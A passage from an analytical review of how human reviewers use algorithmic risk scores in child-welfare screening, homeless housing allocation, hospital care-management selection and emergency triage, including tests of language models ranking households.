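None of these changes is statistically significant. Grimon and Mills have also corrected an earlier draft's joint test of the four gaps. The trial seems to provide no evidence that the score made health disparities worse, and only weak evidence that it reduced them.

Among children who scored below the median, control-group teams investigated about 27% of those who were not Black, and their rate for Black children was about 43 percentage points higher. Access to the score cut that gap by 40 points. Grimon and Mills suggest that seeing a low score led teams to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of with a stereotype. They found no clear increase in harm alongside the drop in investigations.

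But the 170 Black children were split between two trial groups and two score bands, which leaves perhaps 40 in each combination. Siblings share a decision, so there were even fewer separate decisions. Grimon and Mills had registered a version of the test that used the full range of scores instead of a split at the median, and it gave a smaller estimate that was not significant. Across all scores, the gap for Black children fell from 20 points to about 7, but that change was not significant either. In Allegheny, the racial gap narrowed most among high-scoring referrals, where investigation was the default for most cases. Colorado had no such default, and its gap narrowed among low scorers, so the two gaps probably narrowed for different reasons.

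### How the teams chose

Teams in Colorado investigated high and low scorers at about the same rate with or without the tool, and the total number of investigations did not change. If the score protected children, it did not do so in the obvious way, by getting more high scorers investigated.

An earlier draft reported that teams with the score became slightly less likely to investigate children with high scores (p = 0.098). That result came from including 544 children whose cases went to overflow teams that never opened the tool, and it disappeared when Grimon and Mills removed those children from the sample.

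The teams with the score did choose different children. The main test of this uses the same logic as the hypothetical trial of home visits. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, so if the children turned away by teams with the score suffer less harm, those teams recognised more of the children in danger.

In the Colorado trial, children whom the teams turned away had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower in the score group than in the control group. This difference is significant only at the 10% level, but other evidence supports it. Investigators, who normally did not see the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the score group, compared with 6% in the control group.

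The score could help teams find children in danger without leading them to investigate more of the high scorers, partly because the current allegation often determines whether they investigate, whatever the family's history. Many high scorers were also already known to the county, which in the previous year had investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, so another visit might do little for them. In terms of the home-visit example, the model ranks children by need, while the teams may have been considering expected benefit. Grimon and Mills find this explanation the most consistent with their results, but the trial did not measure how much different children gain from an investigation.

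In their notes, teams in the score group were 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059), and 4 points more likely to use words about timing or urgency, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" (p = 0.039). Grimon and Mills infer that having a summary of the family's history let the teams ask what had changed since. These differences are small, and the researchers chose the words because they expected the tool to affect their use. A statistical model that used the topics of a discussion to predict whether the team had the tool did only slightly better than chance.

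The pattern across cases is stronger evidence for this account. Grimon and Mills identified complex cases in three ways: notes that expressed uncertainty, a discussion of at least 15 minutes, or a relevant hospital visit by the child in the previous 180 days. By all three measures, the score reduced harm in complex cases but made almost no difference in simple ones. Among children with a recent hospital visit, the index fell by about 0.3 standard deviations, even though the teams could not see medical records directly. Some of this may be because harm started much higher in complex cases and so had further to fall.

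Still, the number itself may not have mattered much. Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that seeing any score, high or low, simply reminded the teams to think about the family's history.

### Keeping some information for the people

The agency chose to give the model only information about the family's past. This made the model easier to build and reminded workers that the decision needed facts only they had. Suppose a caller alleges that a father threw his son down the stairs, and the tool shows a score of 17. If the model had used the allegation, the team would not know how much it had affected the score, and might count it twice. Because the model leaves the allegation out, the team can treat it as new evidence and weigh it against the score.

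Grimon and Mills think that people may need this kind of advantage to improve on an algorithm. They cite a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which suggests that people and algorithms work best together when the people know more about the task and are aware of what they know. The trial could not test this idea because every team used the same model. If withholding information from the model makes the score less accurate, an agency that lets some decisions go through without review would be relying on a worse score for those decisions without the benefit of people's extra knowledge.

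Deciding in a group may have helped too. State law requires small teams to make these decisions, and Grimon and Mills, who observed the teams, thought colleagues encouraged one another to keep using the tool. The reduction in harm looked larger in bigger teams, but the difference was too uncertain to rely on. Some gaps between groups did narrow more in bigger teams. The county did not set team sizes at random, and nobody in the trial decided alone, so the results may not apply to an agency where screeners use the score on their own.

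### Estimating the algorithm alone

The county could not lawfully have let the score decide which children to investigate, because the law requires some low-risk investigations and forbids some high-risk ones. Grimon and Mills therefore used the control group to estimate what would have happened if the score had decided. They ranked the group's children by score and assumed that the county would investigate the top 30%, the same share as the teams did. Each child then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the teams investigated the child and whether the child's score was in the top 30%.

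| | In the top 30% by score | Below the top 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Outcome known | Assume the child would have been no worse off without an investigation |
| Team did not investigate | Subtract an assumed benefit from the observed harm | Outcome known |

The bottom-left cell uses the formula max(y − R, H), where y is the child's observed harm, R is the assumed benefit of an investigation, and H is the harm index of a child with no relevant hospital visits. If a child's index is 2 and R is 0.5, the estimate is 1.5. A child with no visits stays at H, since an investigation cannot prevent visits that never happened. Grimon and Mills do not know the true benefit, so they repeat the calculation for a range of values of R, each time using the same value for every child.

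The top-right cell assumes that the county could stop investigating all the low-scoring children whom the teams had chosen, without any of them coming to more harm. This very generous assumption makes the result a best case for the algorithm alone. The algorithm beats the control-group teams by construction, so the result can't show whether an algorithm alone would do better than people alone.

As long as the assumed benefit is below one standard deviation, children whose teams had the score did better than in the best case for the algorithm alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. Larger benefits are hard to believe, since they would be at least twice the gap in harm between children in foster care and everyone else.

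The abstract nevertheless states that people with the algorithm "would outperform algorithmic automation in efficiency and equity". On efficiency, this test supports only the weaker claim that following the score alone showed no advantage, even on generous assumptions. The teams matched the best case for following the score alone, and I expect they would do better than any realistic case, because some of the low-scoring children they investigated probably benefited. But the size of any advantage depends on how much those children benefited, which is unknown.

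A second exercise is relevant to defaults like Allegheny's high-risk protocol. Among Colorado children who scored 20 but whom the teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average in the control group and only 0.1 above in the score group. A default might have caught many of these children in the control group but would have added little in the score group. The difference is significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.07), but it suggests that a county can get much of the value of a default just by showing teams the score.

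### Whom the algorithm alone would have selected

Grimon and Mills know which children the ranking would have selected, so they need far fewer assumptions to compare who gets investigated than to compare harm. Relying on the algorithm alone would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the control-group teams did. The estimated gaps in investigations by race, ethnicity, sex and income were smaller when people used the score than they would have been if the score alone had determined whom to investigate, though some of these estimates are imprecise.

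These disparities may be justified, since Hispanic and low-income children also had higher average harm in the control group. Grimon and Mills respond that the extra investigations would not have reduced harm in these groups by more than the teams with the score did. Their response relies on the same assumed benefits as the efficiency estimate, so it is weaker evidence than the count of who would have been investigated. Based on that count, an agency that removed its workers from these decisions would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families, whether or not those families needed it.

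### Trials in other agencies

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2022) ran a trial of a similar tool in another agency. According to Grimon and Mills, it found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but it was too small to detect effects on what later happened to children. The pandemic also disrupted the trial. It randomised by team and day instead of by household, so a family was randomised again with each new report. If the odds are even each time, a child with two reports has only a one-in-four chance of never having a score available. Many children in the control group would therefore have had a score available at some point, which makes any lasting effect of the tool harder to detect.

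A newer trial had a clearer result, and the score seems to have worked differently there. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities widened. But in Colorado, children with high scores got no more investigations or other services, and any fall in later reports was too small to distinguish from zero. The Colorado teams tended to look past the score to other evidence, while the Northampton supervisors followed its ranking more closely, which makes the accuracy of the score and the choice of what it predicts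 matter more.

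## Caseworkers' discretion over housing for homeless people

As in the home-visit example, housing programmes for homeless people have a fixed number of places. According to USC's *CESTTRR Final Report 2023* (2023), the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has since 2012 required the communities it funds to assess homeless people in a standard way and offer housing first to the most vulnerable. A worker asks each household a set of questions, and the answers add up to a score that determines the household's position on a priority list. When housing becomes available, a caseworker may still depart from the list.

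Official policy is to allocate housing by need. But funders often judge an agency by how many of the people it houses stay housed, which gives caseworkers a reason to favour households that are likely to do well. Most of the research described here on how caseworkers handle this conflict comes from St. Louis and from one circle of researchers.

### The questionnaire

The best-known questionnaire is the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT), which the consultancy OrgCode and the non-profit Community Solutions created in 2013. More than 1,000 communities in North America have used it, according to *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025). The version for single adults has 35 questions, such as where the person usually sleeps, and an interviewer needs little training. OrgCode intended communities to consider other information too, but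 many treated the score as their only measure of vulnerability.

The score's reliability is doubtful. *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)* (Brown, Cummings and colleagues, 2018) found that total scores did not significantly predict which of 1,495 people would return to homeless services. The Homeless Hub's (2018) summary of the study lists three possible reasons: the tool itself, the way communities used it, and people's reluctance to tell an interviewer about sensitive matters.

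The score's failure to predict returns to homelessness is weaker evidence against it than it seems. The type of housing people obtained predicted their return better than the score did, and high scorers were supposed to get the most support, which may have kept some of them from returning. The National Alliance to End Homelessness (2022) also cites a study in which the youth version did predict returns. It reports that some answers vary with the interviewer, however. This is harder to defend, because two people with the same needs could be placed far apart on the list.

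There is also evidence of racial bias. *Coordinated Entry Systems* (Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues, 2019) found that people of colour scored lower on average than white people in data from four local homelessness systems. The Alliance counts at least three studies that found unintended racial disparities. Although lower averages alone do not show that a disparity is unwarranted, the questionnaire could easily produce an unwarranted one because much of the score comes from questions about health. Someone who has never seen a doctor about an illness, or doesn't trust the interviewer, may score lower than an equally ill person who reports a diagnosis.

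OrgCode announced in 2020 that it was beginning to withdraw the VI-SPDAT. The following year, HUD started a project to help groups of communities design fairer assessments. Local systems have since taken different approaches. Researchers in Los Angeles worked on revising the existing questionnaires. Portland State University's *coordinated entry tool assessment* describes a new questionnaire that one of Oregon's homelessness systems wrote in 2022. The change has been gradual, and St. Louis still has VI-SPDAT scores for households it assessed between 2021 and 2024.

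### What caseworkers did without a score

Before St. Louis adopted a scoring formula, it left decisions about housing for homeless people largely to caseworkers. Records from that period allow a test of how well caseworkers used their discretion without a formula. *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023) studied households that entered the system between 2007 and 2014. It focused on emergency shelter, which offers a place to stay overnight, and transitional housing, which is scarcer and provides longer-term accommodation with support.

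The researchers first looked for simple rules that could reproduce the caseworkers' decisions. An algorithm used 34 facts about each household to build short decision trees, which are flowcharts with at most four levels of questions. One rule assigned transitional housing to households headed by a man with an income of $666.50 a month or less, if he had called the homelessness hotline before or was under 23. The trees reproduced 9,481 of 12,546 placements, and the researchers treated the other 3,065 as uses of discretion. In 688 of these, the trees predicted shelter but the caseworker chose transitional housing (an upgrade), and in 749 the reverse happened (a downgrade).

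To judge whether caseworkers' discretion helped, the study used a statistical model's estimates of each household's chance of returning to homeless services within two years under each option. The expected benefit of transitional housing is the difference between the two estimates.

They compared the average benefit of the 688 upgraded households with that of 1,000 random groups of the same size, drawn from households for whom the trees predicted shelter. The upgraded households had a higher expected benefit than the random groups, although the caseworkers who chose them had not seen any such estimates. The downgraded households' average was at the 34th percentile of their own random comparison groups, so they stood to lose about as much as households chosen at random.

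Pokharel and colleagues conclude that caseworkers used their discretion to improve outcomes. The upgrades support this, but the downgrades are weaker evidence, because a caseworker who could recognise benefit should have taken places from the people who would gain least. These tests also compare each group with its own pool, whereas the swap formula requires comparing the two groups with each other, so they do not establish that the exchange as a whole improved outcomes.

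Caseworkers also made these exceptions mostly for less vulnerable households, according to a score the researchers built to imitate the VI-SPDAT. If the policy is to allocate housing by need, an upgrade for a less vulnerable household looks like a mistake, even when that household gains a lot from it.

The benefit here is only predicted from recorded facts, and "discretion" means anything that a very short flowchart fails to predict. A more complex model predicted the placements better. Given one household that received transitional housing and one that did not, it ranked the first higher about 94% of the time, compared with 87% for the flowchart. Pokharel and colleagues find this reassuring because it suggests that caseworkers were consistent. But consistent decisions can still be biased, and the simple rules tended to favour men for transitional housing. The researchers suggest that health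 or addiction problems may explain this.

### How predictions change the choice

The St. Louis caseworkers had no predictions. In *Just Resource Allocation?*, Kube, Das and colleagues (2022) tested how predictions might affect such choices, with 458 people recruited online. For each of ten pairs of households, participants chose which one should get transitional housing, knowing that the other would go to a shelter. One household in each pair was more vulnerable, meaning it was more likely to return to homelessness if it got only shelter. The other had the better expected outcome, meaning it was less likely to return to homelessness after transitional housing. Some participants saw only facts about the households, and others also saw predictions of low, medium or high risk.

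In a later task, participants saw only predictions, which revealed the principle each favoured. The table gives the average number of pairs, out of ten, in which they had chosen the household with the better expected outcome.

| Principle the participant favoured | Saw facts only | Saw facts and predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Better outcome | 4.1 | 6.8 |
| Greater vulnerability | 4.4 | 2.7 |

The two kinds of participant made almost the same choices without predictions, but their choices differed more when they had predictions, because each could then act on their own principle. If caseworkers respond in the same way, predictions would make each caseworker more consistent but would also make a family's chances depend more on which caseworker it gets.

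Seeing predictions also seems to have changed the principle participants used to allocate housing. Among participants with a clear preference, 82 of the 126 who had seen predictions in earlier tasks favoured better outcomes, compared with 12 of the 35 who had not. An agency that introduces a risk display could therefore move its staff away from allocating by need without deciding to change its policy.

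The participants were members of the public, not caseworkers, and the group without earlier predictions was small. "Better outcome" is also not quite the same as expected benefit. A household with a 10% risk of returning under either option has a good expected outcome, but transitional housing does not lower its risk.

How often the two principles conflict depends partly on how the predictions are displayed. Kube and colleagues drew random pairs of real households and found that the principles favoured different households in only 1.5% of pairs when the predictions came in three categories, but in 33.5% when they were exact probabilities.

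### When to use an override

The studies so far treat each override as a separate choice. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) treats overrides as limited, because places are scarce and managers may object to too many exceptions. It models a caseworker who has K overrides to use over T periods. In each period, two households compete for one place, and the default gives it to the worse-off household. If the other household would benefit more, an override produces a gain equal to the difference in benefit. Otherwise the gain is zero.

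The caseworker should override only if today's gain is at least as large as the value of saving the override. If V(τ, k) is the most welfare she can expect with τ periods and k overrides left, the threshold is

V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1).

This is the difference between entering the next period with the override and entering it without.

Suppose a caseworker has one override to use within two days. Each day there is a 50% chance that an override would help, and when it would, the gain averages 10. An override saved for tomorrow is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she should use it today only if today's gain is at least 5. If the possible gains are 2 and 18, equally likely, this rule gives her an expected gain of 8.25, compared with 7.5 if she uses the override the first time it would help.

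The paper's main theorem is that the caseworker would override equally often if every household's improvement from housing were multiplied by the same positive number or increased by the same amount. If every improvement were ten times larger, the gains and the threshold would be too. Adding the same amount to every improvement changes neither, because a gain is the difference between two households' improvements. The rate of overrides depends on the shape of the distribution. If the possible gains were 9 and 11 instead of 2 and 18, the average and the threshold would be the same, but every gain would exceed the threshold and she would never wait. When a few cases matter far more than the rest, she should wait for them. Two offices could therefore override at very different rates and both use their discretion well.

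The theorem assumes that gains in different periods are independent and that the caseworker can see each gain exactly. Pokharel and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in the St. Louis records, again using a short decision tree as the default. When 4.4 more people than usual (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds of a downgrade were 19% lower. The odds of an upgrade were 10% higher, though this was significant only at the 10% level. Departures from shelters had the opposite effects. Openings affected whether caseworkers upgraded or downgraded people, but barely changed how often they overrode the default.

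The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. They were higher in October, when the federal fiscal year begins, than in several later months. In December, for example, they were 41% lower than in October.

These patterns match the model only loosely. Caseworkers cannot place anyone in a full programme, so their decisions would track openings even if overrides were unlimited. In the model, only upgrades count against the override budget, but the timing patterns came mainly from downgrades, and neither was statistically significant for upgrades alone. The model also does not readily predict early use of overrides, because in the two-period simulations the caseworker overrode more often in the first period only when all households' improvements were nearly identical.

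Pokharel and colleagues say that the Monday pattern could have a more ordinary explanation. Fewer staff work at weekends, and difficult cases may wait until Monday. They can't rule this out. They also can't check the default against an official rule, because none existed in those years. They used a decision tree to infer the default from the caseworkers' own decisions, so some apparent overrides may be errors in the tree's predictions.

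### Language models as housing allocators

An agency could also ask a language model to rank the households. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel and colleagues gave eight models the same ten pairs of households that Kube and colleagues had used. When the models saw only predictions, seven favoured the household with the better expected outcome, and GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the more vulnerable one. When the models saw only facts about the households, they did not consistently favour either kind of household, much like the human participants.

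A second test used the questionnaires of 1,584 St. Louis households. To keep this data private, the researchers ran two small models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from DeepSeek, on their own computers. The models compared a random 40% of all possible pairs of households, and an algorithm combined the answers into a ranking. The researchers then repeated the process and calculated the rank correlation between runs, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The correlations were between 0.13 and 0.25 for Llama and between 0.03 and 0.48 for DeepSeek, so a household's position depended heavily on the run.

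The rankings also correlated only weakly with VI-SPDAT scores, between −0.20 and 0.22. This counts less against the models, because the prompt asked which household to prioritise for transitional housing, not which was more vulnerable. Rankings that favoured good outcomes would differ from a vulnerability score even if the model assessed every case correctly.

Pokharel and colleagues also tested how well each ranking predicted which households received intensive housing support. In the table, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

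| Ranking | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI-SPDAT | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Llama, two runs | 0.62 and 0.62 | 0.52 and 0.54 | 0.51 and 0.53 |
| DeepSeek, two runs | 0.52 and 0.51 | 0.51 and 0.54 | 0.54 and 0.51 |

The top row may matter most, because the official score barely predicted which families and young people got housing. Caseworkers may have often departed from the score, or suitable housing may not have been available when high-scoring households needed it. In either case, an official priority list can have little to do with who gets housing.

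*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on the same records and added a second test of consistency. A model contradicts itself if it puts household A before B, B before C, and C before A. If r is the share of trios with such a loop, a standard measure of consistency for long lists is about 1 − 4r. Deciding every pair by coin toss would produce loops in a quarter of trios and a score of zero, while loops in 5% of trios would give 0.8. Llama contradicted itself least within a run, but Qwen, a model from Alibaba, gave the most similar rankings from one run to the next. An agency that ran only one of these tests could pick the wrong model for its purposes, and neither test would detect a bias that was the same every time.

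These models are far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, which may be more consistent. The researchers also did not ask caseworkers to rank the same households twice, so the studies have no human benchmark for consistency. In *Beyond Automation*, Pokharel (2025) argues from the St. Louis work that AI should assist caseworkers, not replace them. He may be right, but that work studied caseworkers and language models separately, so it does not test caseworkers assisted by AI.

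Inconsistency can even make a ranking look fairer, because it makes the ranking less accurate. *The Accuracy Trap* (Moon, Tamura and Guha, 2026) shows mathematically that when places are scarce, a more accurate ranking widens the gap between groups whose average need differs. Suppose group A's average need is half a standard deviation above group B's, and only people who score at least two standard deviations above group B's average get a place. A perfect score would select 6.7% of group A and 2.3% of group B. A score whose correlation with need is only 0.5 would select 4.0% of group A and still 2.3% of group B.

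Moon and colleagues tested their theory on child-welfare and cancer data, not housing. They suggest that caseworkers' discretion can narrow gaps in the same way, by adding noise, but the St. Louis placements were too predictable to be well described as noise. In the example, the noisy score narrows the gap by missing people in group A who need help, much as random swaps did in the home-visit programme. That would make the result fairer only if the measured difference in need was wrong.

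## Hospital scores for extra care and urgent treatment, and the clinicians who review them

American health systems run care-management programmes much like the home visits in the invented example. Patients with complex illnesses get extra attention from nurses and extra primary-care appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems rely on commercial scores to help choose patients. By industry estimates, they apply such scores to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

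*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used scores. Outside researchers rarely see how a commercial score works, but this team had its inputs, its predictions and the patients' later health records. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. All were insured, and the score did not use race as an input.

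### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

The score was meant to find patients with complex health needs, but it predicted the next year's medical spending. It did this well for both Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Anyone who checked the score only against spending would have found little wrong.

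But spending was a poor measure of illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical barriers such as transport and childcare, and to distrust and discrimination in medicine. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, so differences in how doctors record diagnoses did not fully explain the gap.

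To estimate how this affected selection, the researchers simulated swaps at the 97th percentile cutoff. They replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of patients above the cutoff who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That is a very large change, but no hospital could have achieved it by adopting a better score. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which nobody knows in advance, and it brought in no sick white patients from below the cutoff. The researchers also trained two models, which give a more realistic comparison. Among patients scored in the top 3%, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% were Black when it predicted active chronic conditions.

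### What the doctors' review changed

The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary-care doctors, who received information from the patients' records and considered whether the patients would benefit from enrolling.

The doctors could depart considerably from the score's ranking. Only 1.3% of the sample enrolled, less than half the number above the upper cutoff, so not everyone in the "automatic" group got a place. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who enrolled with those who would have been selected under four simulated ways of filling the same number of places.

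| How the places are filled | Black share of those enrolled | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment, after doctors' review | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 7.6% |

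If the doctors had corrected the bias, the share of Black patients among those they enrolled would have been higher than under random selection from people with similar scores. It was 0.9 percentage points higher, a difference well within chance (P = 0.83). Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the figures are also compatible with no correction. Selecting patients by predicted health would have raised that share by 10.9 points over the same baseline.

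The enrolled patients also had no more chronic illness than a random choice would have produced (last column). But the doctors could have found much sicker patients without any change to the score. Choosing by predicted health within each score band would have reached patients with almost twice as much chronic illness and achieved most of the racial correction (third row).

This comparison may make the doctors' judgement look worse than it was. The hospital had asked them who would benefit, and a patient with five well-controlled conditions may gain less from a nurse than a patient with two uncontrolled ones. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended, and nobody knows whom the doctors would have chosen without the score. The study is strong evidence that this review did not correct this bias, but weaker evidence about doctors' judgement in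 general.

A doctor reviewing one patient at a time would also have had trouble noticing the bias. Suppose a Black patient has five chronic conditions and a score at the 90th percentile. The patient's file wouldn't show that white patients with the same score typically have four, because seeing that pattern requires comparing thousands of patients.

Doctors can correct a biased score when they already know which way it errs. In Stanford HAI's *When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail* (2020), Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor of medicine, gives the example of a common formula that overestimates heart-disease risk for East Asian patients. Doctors usually consider prescribing statins when the ten-year risk reaches 7.5%, but they often use a different cutoff for these patients. This adjusts for the error across the whole group, so doctors don't have to discover it in each patient.

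### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the model's inputs and training process but changed its target to an index that combined health with cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

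When the model predicted chronic conditions instead of cost, the 3% of patients with the highest scores accounted for less of the spending in the hospital's data (12.1%, down from 16.5%) but more of the chronic illness (14.8%, up from 10.5%). That seems a good trade-off for a programme meant to help sick people, but a health system that wants to save money might hesitate to make the change.

A score that predicts health still misses illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed. It also still ranks patients by need, and health systems assume that the sickest will benefit most from care management. Shah warns that it "might be wishful thinking" to expect that correcting the prediction will also correct the benefits.

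Shah's team had tested a different remedy, which adjusts a model so that its errors are more similar across groups. The adjustments achieved this but made predictions less reliable, and Shah said they could make the model worse for everybody. He would therefore also consider human review, or abandoning the algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues got their improvement by changing the target, without any such adjustment, so Shah's results don't count against that approach.

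The 84% reduction came from a test, which could not show who would enrol once hospitals used the changed algorithm. In 2019 the researchers and the manufacturer still only hoped to include the change in a future version. Fixing one product would also leave many others that predict cost. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The review *AI Triage in Primary Care* (2026) still cites cost-based scores as a warning to designers of new tools.

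### Urgency scores in emergency departments

Prompt attention is scarce in an emergency department. A triage nurse decides how urgently each new patient needs care, and moving one patient forward makes others wait. The nurse has to decide quickly, in three to five minutes per patient according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* (2026), a study from China. Many American hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Undertriage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and overtriage means rating them as more urgent.

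Nurses make many triage errors without any algorithm. Sax and colleagues studied more than five million visits to 21 hospitals and found overtriage in 28.9% and undertriage in 3.3%, according to Relias Media's *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*. Brooks (2024), in *Triage*, reports from the same study that Black patients' risk of undertriage was 18.5% higher than white patients'. If the rate for white patients were 3.3%, about six more Black patients than white patients would be undertriaged in every thousand.

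Hospital records may not show the true size of such gaps. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026) notes that unequal access to healthcare confounds comparisons of real patients, so a difference in ratings could reflect bias or a correct assessment. The researchers instead filmed several actors presenting the same four cases, each with a known correct rating.

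A study of nearly 50,000 emergency department visits at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, tested whether nurses know something that an algorithm misses. Over two months, more than 500 nurses at seven hospitals predicted which patients would need admission, and researchers compared their predictions with those of a model trained on over a million earlier visits. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not significantly improve accuracy, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*.

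This result counts against the hope that a person who meets the patient will always add useful information. If the nurses had noticed many broken-leg cues that affected admission, the combined prediction should have been better. But the researchers combined the two predictions themselves, and a nurse who sees the model's output might question the patient differently, as the Colorado teams seem to have done with their reports. Needing admission is also different from needing urgent treatment. A patient with a severe allergic reaction may need treatment within minutes and go home the same day, while a frail patient who will certainly be admitted can sometimes wait.

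*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared nurses' and two language models' urgency ratings for about 1,500 children with physicians' ratings.

| Who rated the child | Same rating as the physician | Agreement beyond chance (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 53.1% | 0.42 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 76.1% | 0.69 |
| Grok 3 | 47.0% | 0.31 |

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. One model did much better than the nurses and the other did worse, so a hospital cannot infer much about one product from another's results. Newer models have since replaced both. The figures cover humans and algorithms working separately, so they do not show how well a nurse would do after seeing a model's suggestion. They also treat the physician as correct, so a nurse who spotted a danger that the physician missed would score lower for it.

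High agreement between nurses and a triage algorithm does not alone show that the algorithm improves triage, though studies often report it as a benefit. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* gives agreement rates of 76% to 92% between algorithms and expert nurses. It also cites a Chinese emergency department where triage became 23% faster after the hospital introduced such a system. If nurses and the algorithm agree on every patient, speed is the only thing the algorithm can improve. High agreement could also reflect automation bias if nurses see the algorithm's suggestion before they rate the patient.

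Disagreements are more informative if someone finds out who was right. The trade publication TechTarget reports a case at UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts, where a nurse disagreed with a triage tool's assessment of how ill a patient was. About 20 minutes later the patient had a seizure, and the nurse decided that the tool, called KATE AI, had been right. Stories like this may persuade staff to trust a tool, but they are poor evidence because people rarely tell stories about a nurse who correctly ignored the tool and whose patient waited safely.

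A hospital could properly test how nurses review an algorithm's suggestions by asking them to rate each patient before and after seeing the suggestion. It could then compare the nurse's first rating, the algorithm's suggestion and the nurse's final rating for every patient. The missing-outcome problem should be milder than in child protection or housing, because most patients eventually see a doctor whatever their rating. Some of the problem would remain, because early treatment can prevent the emergency that would have shown that the rating was right.

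There is little evidence on missed serious cases. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a 2025 review, found that researchers had tested few systems outside the place where they were developed. Another review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026), covers tools used mainly outside hospitals. Undertriage ranged from 2% to 17.2%, partly because the studies it covers defined undertriage differently, and no study reported a serious adverse event caused by the tool. But the study with the 2% rate had only 581 assessments, so even if researchers had followed up every one and found no serious harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 200.

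Commercial interests are another reason for caution. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), an economic evaluation at several American sites, has eight authors, three of whom list Danaher Diagnostics as their employer.

Results for different groups of patients are even scarcer. According to *AI Triage in Primary Care*, evaluations of language-based tools rarely account for dialect or limited English, and there is little data on how digital triage affects ethnic minorities and people on low incomes. A model trained to predict nurses' past ratings will learn any tendency to underrate the urgency of Black patients' conditions, and a nurse with the same tendency will then agree with the model's ratings.

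### What clinicians and patients expect from review

The interviews and surveys below show what people hope a reviewer will do, but none measured whether review improved anyone's care.

In Kingston, Canada, a hospital offered an AI triage system to patients waiting to see a psychiatrist. Between October 2023 and March 2024, 101 patients wrote about their difficulties and filled in questionnaires. The system rated the severity of their symptoms and recommended a level of urgency for seeing a psychiatrist and a type of online therapy. A psychiatrist had to confirm every recommendation before it took effect, which makes the psychiatrist a gate in Baum and Laux's sense.

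Knyahnytskyi, Eadie and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions and insights*, analysed written survey answers from 45 of these patients. Many liked getting care faster, and several wanted a person to check the system. One thought AI could miss a "gut" feeling and anyone who "fits outside the box". Another worried the AI had diagnosed depression when the real problem was ADHD. The system did not make diagnoses, and a psychiatrist had approved its recommendation, but this patient still thought the machine had made the decision. A reviewer whom patients never meet may not reassure them much. The survey answers are not enough to tell whether the psychiatrist's check was more than a formality. The researchers' lab developed the system, and the patients who chose to answer may have had stronger views than the rest.

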